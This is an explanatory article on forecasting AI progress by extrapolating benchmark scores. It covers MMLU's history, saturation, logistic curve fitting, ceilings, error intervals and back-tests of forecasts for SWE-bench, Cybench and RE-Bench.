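# Forecasting AI progress from benchmark scores, and why extrapolation is unreliable

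## What it means to forecast AI progress from test scores

Researchers measure artificial intelligence largely with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, people can compare scores across models and over time. To forecast progress, they plot the best scores against time, fit a curve, and extend it to estimate when scores will pass some level, such as 90%.

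Forecasters usually plot the *frontier score*, the best score any known model has reached on the benchmark by a given date. Because it tracks the best result so far, it never falls. It includes only models with reported results, and a laboratory may have a stronger model for months before the public hears of it.

A forecaster can predict the frontier score on a given date, or the date when it will reach a given level. The error in a score forecast cannot exceed the width of the scale, but the error in a date forecast has no limit. Where progress is slow, a curve that is two points too high can give a date that is a year too early. If the chosen level is above the highest score the test allows, the frontier score will never reach it.

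Extrapolating benchmark scores cannot establish what a future score would show about a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, reported that o1 had outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve. Similarly, a prediction that AI will "reach expert level by 2028" can be right about the score and the date but wrong that the score shows expert-level ability.

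### How a model gets a score

The best-documented example is MMLU, a test of broad knowledge introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, mostly from practice exams and other free material online. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test itself uses 14,079 of them, and the rest serve as examples or for tuning.

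To test GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, the researchers began each prompt with a line naming the subject, added up to five sample questions with their answers, then gave the real question followed by the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of questions on which that letter matches the answer key, so lucky guesses count as correct answers.

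Pure guessing therefore earns about 25%, which is the test's *floor*, the score of a model with no relevant ability. Untrained crowd workers got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%. That figure deserves some suspicion because they used the 95th percentile of human test-takers where exam statistics existed and made an educated guess where they did not. Developers later treated it as the human score to beat.

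### MMLU from 2020 to 2026

The first results show how a floor on scores can hide a trend. GPT-3 came in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, so a roughly fivefold increase in size made almost no difference. The model with 175 billion parameters scored 43.9%. Anyone who plotted only the three smaller models would have seen a nearly flat line and might have concluded that size did not matter.

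The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, starts his history of the test with GPT-2 at 32.4% and GPT-3 at 43.9%. Both figures are correct, but they are hard to compare because the researchers gave GPT-2 extra training on question-answering data and gave GPT-3 only sample questions in its prompt. GPT-3's score was also not the highest of 2020. The same researchers reported 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a model with only 11 billion parameters that had been trained on other question sets.

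Scores then entered a steep middle stretch, in which a test separates models well and each generation gains many points. The table lists some of the high scores along the way, taken from the leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues kept, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), Google's report *Gemini* (2023) and OpenAI's o1 announcement.

| Date | Model | MMLU score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
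| 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | Trained on other question sets |
| 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | Sample questions in the prompt |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | Sample questions in the prompt |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | Sample questions in the prompt |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Sample questions in the prompt |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | Consensus of 32 reasoned answers |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 92.3% | One answer after long reasoning |

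From UnifiedQA to GPT-4, the frontier score on MMLU rose 37.5 points in two and a half years, or 15 points a year. A straight line drawn at that pace from March 2023 would have reached 100% in early 2024. Instead, the score rose about six points over the next eighteen months. It was nearing the *ceiling*, the highest score attainable in practice. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling at roughly 93%. Later models did not raise the frontier score further. Lee lists GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in 2025, below o1-preview and little above GPT-4o's 88.7% in 2024.

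By then the test had stopped ranking models sensibly. The full o1 scored 90.8% on MMLU, below the preview version's 92.3%, although it beat the preview by 94.8% to 85.5% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. This is called *saturation*, which occurs when top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better.

The size of a meaningful difference between scores depends on the source of the noise. Lee suggests that the whole spread between 88% and 93% could be random. Sampling error alone is too small to explain that spread, since the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), or about a quarter of a point for a score of 90% on 14,079 questions. The choice of prompt has a much larger effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts MMLU's sensitivity to prompt variations at around 4 to 5%, about the width of the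 whole spread.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation across 60 benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise them. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. It was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the researchers class as high saturation.

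The count of 29 saturated benchmarks is less certain than it looks. The researchers replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating. On MMLU, this would turn 14,079 questions into about 119 and raise the standard error from a quarter of a percentage point to nearly three points. When they used the true number instead, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The index also takes the best observed score as its ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

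Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may mean models have mastered a skill, if the test is valid and the skill is well defined. But it still leaves a forecaster with little new data. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, and cautions that a company may drop a test because of cost or positioning as well as saturation. A prediction about MMLU in 2026 therefore has few new results to check it against. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, appeared in 2024. By early 2026 its top fifteen models all scored above 87%, with the leader at 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI.

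### What moves a score

Scores rise over time because developers change several things at once, and a plot of scores against dates doesn't show those changes. The trend continues only while the changes together keep raising scores at the same rate.

The most familiar is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into *pretraining*, in which the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next piece of text across huge quantities of writing. Larger models and more text both require more compute. On the test created by Hendrycks and colleagues, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, up from 26.0% for the next largest, but they were unsure that scaling up alone would solve the test. They noted that a model ten times larger needed about five times as much data, and there is little writing on the more esoteric subjects. GPT-4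 nearly doubled GPT-3's score within three years. It is hard for outsiders to determine how much of that gain came from compute, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute.

Better algorithms raise the score that can be achieved with a given amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and scored 60.0%. Chinchilla, released by the same laboratory a few months later, had only 70 billion but scored 67.5%, because its developers had found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, or about 36 over two years. A forecaster who tracks only the growth of computing power will therefore tend to predict dates that are too late.

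*Reinforcement learning* usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behavior more likely. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human ratings, so in 2023 a forecaster of exam scores could mostly ignore the technique. OpenAI later used it to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning. o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, but on MMLU the scores were 90.8% and 88.0%. The same advance in method can thus produce a large gain on one benchmark and a small gain on another, depending on how much room for improvement the test had left.

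*Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and extra computing at run time. It can change a score without any change to the model. With five sample questions in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google's testers then had the model write out 32 chains of reasoning for each question and used the consensus answer if enough of them agreed, or a single direct answer otherwise. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 90.04%, while GPT-4's, also with 32 samples, rose only to 87.29%. *Gemini* presents Gemini Ultra as the first model to pass the human expert estimate of 89.8%. Whether a forecast that a model would reach 90% on MMLU by December 2023 was correct therefore depended on a testing method that the forecast probably never mentioned.

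The effect can be larger on tests where scores have more room to rise. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reports that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function selected from 1,000 attempts.

Much of the work of eliciting a model's abilities now happens in a *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI's system generated many candidate programs for each problem, tried them on test cases and chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, whereas submitting 50 at random would have earned 156. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 points without any selection, passing the gold-medal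 threshold. A single frontier score on such a contest therefore means little unless the reader knows how many submissions were allowed.

### Who relies on the dates

Developers use forecasts to prepare for models they have not yet built. Several have set safety thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and those safeguards take time to design and test. OpenAI says that predicting capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. If the forecast date is too late, the model arrives before its safeguards are ready. If the date is too early, developers spend money on precautions nobody needs yet and hold back useful products, and a few false alarms make people more likely to ignore the next warning.

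Governments face the same trade-off, but they act more slowly because a law can take years to pass. Benchmark scores already inform policy and regulation, as Akhtar and colleagues observe. If legislators expect a capability in five years and it arrives in two, they will be regulating something that companies have already sold widely. They may also act on a forecast that doesn't come true and be left with rules based on a test that no longer measures anything of interest.

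Researchers often use the forecast as a baseline for normal progress, so that they can spot a departure from it. Ho and colleagues propose watching for a sudden acceleration, which might mean that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. In simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If the baseline is wrong, researchers could miss an acceleration or report one that hasn't happened.

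Test builders also have to guess how long a new test will last. Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult set of questions on subjects from chemistry to law, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. Lee reports that the best score had reached 44.7% by April 2026. If a team plans for a test to last a decade and it lasts two years, the team has to start writing questions again. Meanwhile, everyone else's forecasts rely on a test that distinguishes less and less well between models.

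## The mathematics of turning scores into a date

A straight line like the one through MMLU's early scores eventually passes 100%, the highest possible score. Forecasters therefore usually fit an *S-curve*, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off below a ceiling. Ho and colleagues justify this shape by arguing that models score about 0% while a test is far too hard and about 100% once it is far too easy, and that in between, accuracy should rise roughly in line with ability. This argument gives an S-curve of scores against ability, so to get one over time, the forecaster must also assume that ability grows at a steady pace.

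### The log-odds projection

The most common S-curve is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It equals 0.5 at x = 0 and approaches 0 or 1 as x moves far in either direction. The forecaster writes the frontier score at time t, as a fraction between 0 and 1, as

p(t) = σ(at + b)

where a sets the pace and b sets the level at t = 0. One of the methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits this curve to the frontier scores alone and ignores every other model.

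Rearranging the equation gives p/(1 − p) = e^(at + b). The left side is the odds of a correct answer. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = at + b

The left side is now the *log-odds*, or logit, of the score. Because the right side is a straight line, the forecaster can convert each frontier score to log-odds, fit a line through the points and extend it. The line reaches a chosen level p* at

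t* = (logit(p*) − b)/a

which is the *threshold date*.

Steady progress on this scale multiplies the odds by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 81 to 1 at 98.8%. If the best score takes two years to rise from 50% to 90%, it will take another two years to reach 98.8%.

If a test has a floor f and a ceiling c, the forecaster first replaces p with (p − f)/(c − f), the share of the usable range covered. A model that scores slightly below the floor, as one of the small GPT-3 models did on MMLU, has no log-odds, because its rescaled score is negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The forecaster has to drop such a point or adjust it by hand.

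### Four curves through two scores

Suppose the best model scores 2% on a test with no floor, and the best model a year later scores 5%. The log-odds are −3.89 and −2.94, so the slope a is 0.95 per year. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 5.14 above the latest point. At that slope, the best score would reach 90% in 5.14 / 0.95 = 5.4 more years.

Other curves pass through the same two points. A straight line gains 3 points a year and needs about 28 years to cover the remaining 85. Exponential growth multiplies the score by 2.5 each year and reaches 90% in 3.2 years, but about six weeks later it exceeds 100%, which is impossible. A Gompertz curve, an S-curve that slows earlier and more gradually than the logistic, takes 12.5 years.

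| Curve | One year after the 5% score | Two years after | Three years after | Years from 5% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 8% | 11% | 14% | 28 |
| Gompertz | 10% | 17% | 26% | 12.5 |
| Logistic | 12% | 26% | 47% | 5.4 |
| Exponential | 12.5% | 31% | 78% | 3.2 |

Another year of data would barely help to distinguish the four curves, because their predictions for that year lie within 4.5 points of each other and a score of 12% on a 100-question test has a standard error of more than 3 points. The curves separate clearly only after two or three years, and by then exponential growth would have brought the score most of the way to 90%.

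Scores cannot exceed 100%, so neither a straight line nor an exponential can describe them indefinitely, but this limit does not determine which S-curve to use. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) makes this point about the logistic curve and the similar probit curve, which uses the cumulative normal distribution. On the invented test, the logistic gives 5.4 years and the probit gives 7.2.

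Costa also shows how the scale affects comparisons between tests. For six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa regressed the MMLU-Pro scores on the MMLU scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a gain on MMLU corresponds to an equal gain on MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.04 in probit units and 1.31 in percentage points. Someone who continued an MMLU trend with MMLU-Pro scores would see about the same pace of progress in log-odds but a pace almost a third faster in percentage points. With only six models, the 95% interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so the pace may differ between the tests even in log-odds.

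Real frontier scores are often not enough to choose between curves either. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to five benchmarks and compared them by AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower is better, and statisticians usually treat differences under about two as negligible. On MMLU the three values were 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. On GPQA Diamond the straight line did much worse, at 29.6, but the logistic and Gompertz curves were at 16.7 and 16.8. On MATH the straight line did best, even though it must eventually pass 100%.

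### The ceiling

Now suppose the scores are 20% and, a year later, 40%. With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic curve reaches 90% about 2.7 years after the second score. If a few faulty questions lower the ceiling to 92%, it takes about 4.0 years, because 90% now lies in the flat part at the top of the curve. The ceiling matters far less for a lower target such as 50%, which the curve reaches in about five months in both cases.

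The forecaster cannot easily use the scores to tell which of the two ceilings is right. A year after the 40% result, the curves predict 64.0% and 62.6%, a gap of 1.4 points, while the standard error on 100 questions is nearly 5 points. An audit of the questions is more informative, but it may come years after the forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* assumed a ceiling of 100% for tests scored as percentages.

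Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data contain so little information about the ceiling. A logistic curve with growth rate k and ceiling L satisfies

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = ky, which describes exponential growth and does not contain L. Early points therefore give a good estimate of the growth rate but a poor estimate of the ceiling, and the reverse is true of points after the midpoint.

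Even unlimited data without any error may not reveal where an S-curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Curves with different ceilings are identical until one of them reaches half its ceiling. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but the researchers call the result "spurious certainty" because it comes from the assumed formula.

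In one simulation, researchers took five noisy readings from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Those averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer. They found that in practice, early fits tend to place the *inflection point*, where growth starts to slow, close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. As an example, they cite decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, while production kept rising.

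Krakauer's fits are consistent with this account. For MMLU, where scores had already leveled off, the fitted ceiling was 94%, close to the 93% implied by Gema and colleagues' audit of the questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 104%.

Forecasters know that a percentage score cannot exceed 100, but some measures have no such limit. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted exponential growth to these horizons. METR noted that the early part of a logistic curve looks much the same as exponential growth, so predicting a plateau before growth slows is "essentially impossible".

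*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. That is about five months before the newest model in the data was released, which is consistent with the bias Sandberg and colleagues describe. When Ge and colleagues instead modeled basic ability and reasoning as two S-curves multiplied together, the inflection point for reasoning fell on June 6, 2026.

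The single logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the most weight to the longest and most recent ones, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that the data alone cannot rule out either kind of growth.

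### Sampling error and lopsided dates

The calculations so far treat scores as exact. If the test with scores of 2% and 5% has 100 questions, the standard error of the 5% score is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 2.2 points. The forecast extrapolates the 3-point gain between the two scores, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that gain is 2.6 points. In log-odds, the slope is 0.95 with a standard error of about 0.85.

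This formula is also unreliable at such low scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the formula's error estimate shrinks to zero as a score approaches 0% or 100%, so a model with no correct answers would appear to have an ability of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. A better method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. For five correct answers out of 100, it gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. Related questions, such as several about the same passage, add more uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error.

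A larger test reduces the error, but the range of dates remains lopsided. With 800 questions, the standard error of the slope falls to about 0.3. If the latest score is held at 5% and only the slope varies, the frontier reaches 90% in 5.4 years at the central estimate, 4.1 years at a slope of 1.25 (one standard error higher) and 7.9 years at 0.65 (one standard error lower). An error of the same size can therefore move the date 1.3 years earlier or 2.5 years later, depending on its direction. Two standard errors either way give a range of 3.3 to 14.7 years.

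The asymmetry arises because the slope is in the denominator of the formula for t*. As the slope approaches zero, the date moves later without limit. On the 100-question test, a 95% interval for the slope includes zero, so the interval for the date has no upper end. The average of the possible dates is then meaningless, so the median is a better summary.

The same asymmetry appears in published forecasts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* estimated that AI would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, around March 2026. The 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, which is five months before the estimate to eighteen months after it. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the paper estimated December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

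An error in the current level changes the forecast date much less than an error in the slope does. METR gives an example that starts from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, they reach one working month (167 hours) in 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

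When progress comes in large steps, the range of possible dates can be wider, even if the average pace is known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which random discoveries speed up later research. Many small discoveries produce a narrow range of arrival times, while a few large ones produce a wide range with a long tail of late dates. In the paper's numerical examples, large steps also made early arrival more likely.

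### Few points, each of them a record

Ordinary regression works best with many independent observations, but frontier scores are few and not independent. Krakauer had only seven to ten frontier points per benchmark. For MMLU, he fitted a four-parameter logistic curve to just seven. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* notes that frontier models are scarce "almost by definition", since most new models do not set a record.

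Taking the best score also selects for luck. Suppose five models would each get 50% in the long run, and each takes a 100-question test with independent errors. The highest of the five scores will average about 56%, and with twenty such models it will average about 59%. The best score can therefore rise merely because more companies are testing models. Plotting only record-setting models also hides stalls, because a year without a record adds no point and the fitted line stays as steep as before.

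Successive models are also related. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on overlapping collections of internet text, and optimize it for known benchmarks. Ten frontier points therefore carry less information than ten independent measurements would, and a standard error that ignores this will be too small.

With so few points, a good fit can hide a change of pace. For example, the frontier's log-odds might rise by 0.4 a year for five years and by 0.7 in the sixth, taking the score from 5% to 27% and then to 43%. A single line through the seven yearly log-odds values has an R² of 0.99, so it accounts for 99% of the variation. Its slope is 0.43 a year, and it reaches a score of 90% about six years after the last point. If the latest pace continues, the score reaches 90% in about three and a half years. R² is high despite the change of pace because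 most of the variation comes from the long rise, which a single line fits well.

METR had too few models to tell whether growth in its time horizons had really sped up or the apparent change was noise. The exponential fit for 2019–2025 had an R² of at least 0.96 and a doubling time of 207 days, but the estimate from the 2024 models alone was 143 days. METR recommended a formal test for a change in slope once more data arrived.

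### What a bootstrapped interval includes

Forecasters often calculate intervals by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new data set at random from the original one, so that some points appear several times and others not at all, then refit the curve and record the date when it crosses the threshold. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates forms a 95% interval. The interval reflects variation in whatever the forecaster resampled, such as the models, the test questions or repeated attempts at the same question.

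METR used 10,000 random variations of its data to estimate when AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month. It varied the tasks, runs, models, human completion times and some statistical settings. The resulting 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. When METR used only the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026, before the interval began. METR attributed most of its uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to whether the results would carry over to real work, neither of which the calculation covered.

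The usual bootstrap also leaves out uncertainty about which curve to fit. Every repetition refits the same formula, so bootstrapping a logistic curve shows how much the forecast date varies with the data, but not whether a Gompertz curve would have been a better choice. Adding questions to the test would narrow the interval without reducing that uncertainty.

The omission may be tolerable when measuring a model that already exists. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried eleven alternative ways of relating task length to success, which changed the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. The bootstrapped intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction, so estimates from reasonable alternatives generally fell within them.

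The choice of curve matters more in extrapolation, because the curves move apart as the forecast extends further ahead. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time horizon data, fitted four growth paths to the models' underlying ability. One was a straight line, two bent upward and one leveled off. They predicted held-out results about equally well, but the path that leveled off almost never reached one-month tasks, while the other three always did eventually. A forecaster can combine such curves into a single, wider interval, but has to decide how much to weight each one, and past scores offer little guidance.

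## Back-tests of curve fitting

A forecaster who cannot tell which curve is right can at least use a *back-test* to check how well each one would have predicted past scores. This means fitting each curve only to the scores of older models and comparing its predictions for later models with their actual scores.

At the end of 2022, someone could have forecast MMLU scores by drawing a straight line in log-odds through the frontier scores of 48.9% from September 2020 and 75.2% from October 2022. The line gives 79% for March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and 90% for September 2024, when o1-preview scored 92.3%. The second error is smaller, despite the longer forecast, because the curve and the scores had both flattened by then. The line also reaches 90% about ten months after Gemini Ultra did, so the forecast looks less accurate when its error is measured in months instead of percentage points.

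A back-test is fair only if no later information influences the forecast. A researcher who leaves the later scores out of the fit, but tries six methods and reports the most accurate one, has still used those scores to choose the method. Holding out a random quarter of the models doesn't work either, because the fit will then include models newer and stronger than some of the held-out ones. Costa recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast also publish a frozen back-test protocol.

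### Predicting scores from training compute

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, a 2023 study published as a paper in 2024, used training compute to predict scores for 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. When Owen extrapolated aggregate scores across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. Errors on single tasks were fat-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest.

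Averaging over many tasks reduces the forecast error because some of the errors cancel. If the typical error on each of 20 tasks is 20 points and the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. A forecast about one skill, such as finding a security flaw, does not benefit from this averaging.

Owen also had to make the compute figures comparable. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Owen replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that should give the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text.

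An error of 6 points is good, but it is for predictions made from a known amount of compute, not for a given date. If compute doubles every nine months, as *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* assumes for large training runs, a tenfold rise takes two and a half years. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 90 over that time.

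### One measure from many scores

Compute is also a poor guide to benchmark scores when comparing developers, because some get better performance from the same amount. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses a measure calculated from the scores themselves.

Ruan and colleagues collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests, including MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems and a programming test. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models. This first component, called PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three components accounted for about 97%. Because PC-1 draws on all eight tests, they interpret it as general capability.

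Their method has two equations. Within a family f, capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The score p on some other test is then an S-curve in capability:

p ≈ σ(β·S + α)

The family's efficiency appears only in the first equation, so models from every family can be used to fit the second, even if their developers keep the compute secret.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute, including on tasks where small models score barely above chance. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the fit. The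 predictions were still accurate. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary back-test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that were not yet out.

They have much less evidence on *agents*, models that act over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, which left only GPT-4 and Claude 2 to test the predictions on in one benchmark and only GPT-4 in the other. The predictions were accurate, but one or two models per benchmark are too few to show how often such predictions fail.

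The method also needs the new model's scores on the standard tests before it can predict the model's score on another test. Predicting what the best model will score next year therefore requires a forecast of capability as well.

### Six routes to the frontier score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from February 2025, added this step and compared six methods. Two fit an S-curve directly to the frontier scores, using either release date or training compute as the input. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to an intermediate measure of frontier models' capability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The second step uses all models, on the assumption that the link between capability and score is the same at the frontier as elsewhere.

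The two intermediate measures were PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Elo ratings have no ceiling and exist for almost every public frontier model. However, a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, and that pool changes over time.

The researchers used 38 models that had both an Elo rating and scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the hardest level of MATH. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and tested each method with an *expanding window*: they fitted it to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, then fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. When they calculated PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and used only the data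 available at that point.

They measured accuracy by *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight than a simple average would. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.082 is about 8 percentage points. The table gives the errors on frontier models.

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
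| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method used date to predict PC-1 and then PC-1 to predict the score, while the least accurate used compute to predict Elo and then Elo to predict the score. Forecasts from date were more accurate than forecasts from compute when they went through either PC-1 or Elo, but slightly less accurate when they predicted the score directly.

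The researchers suggest that release date predicts the scores of frontier models because it reflects everything that improves over time, both the growth in compute and the better algorithms. The compute figure includes only pretraining, so it misses the algorithms and any later training. This argument applies only to the frontier. When the researchers predicted the scores of all models, including small and cheap ones, date was the worst of four predictors, with an error of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute and 0.068 for PC-1. Companies release weak models alongside strong ones every month, so release date is a poor guide to a model's score unless the model is one of the best.

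The table's two columns are also less directly comparable than they appear, because the researchers defined the frontier separately for each input. A model is on the frontier by date if no earlier model scored higher, and by compute if no model with less compute scored higher. The two columns can therefore include errors for different models.

Forecasters often can't fit a curve to training compute because they have too few estimates of it. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The developers of the best models are the least likely to disclose compute, so a curve fitted to the known figures describes a different group of models from those that set records.

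The ranking of the six routes may be unreliable, because few of the 38 models were on the frontier and the two best routes differ by only 0.013. Some of the test windows were as short as two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. The comparison also lacks a naive baseline, such as predicting that the best score will not change, which might do quite well over two months.

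*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does include this baseline, known as *persistence*. It tested how well several methods predicted the next period's evaluations using only those from earlier periods. In monthly tests, every time-series method, including simple linear extrapolation, beat persistence. Averaging all past scores equally did substantially worse than methods that took account of their order. The trend therefore contains some useful information, at least for forecasts one month ahead.

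### The forecasts for January 2026

For its real forecasts, the six-route comparison used the second-best route, from date to Elo to score, because not every frontier model had the scores needed for PC-1. The forecasts covered three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software problems), Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research). On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts.

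They made two kinds of forecast because scores on these tests depend so much on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from simple scaffolds, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best published results. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast was 54% and the high-elicitation forecast was 87%.

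The best results at the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compiled them to score a survey. The table compares them with the high-elicitation forecasts, except on RE-Bench, where the researchers made only a low-elicitation forecast. The starting scores are the best known around the end of 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 | Forecast minus result |
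| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

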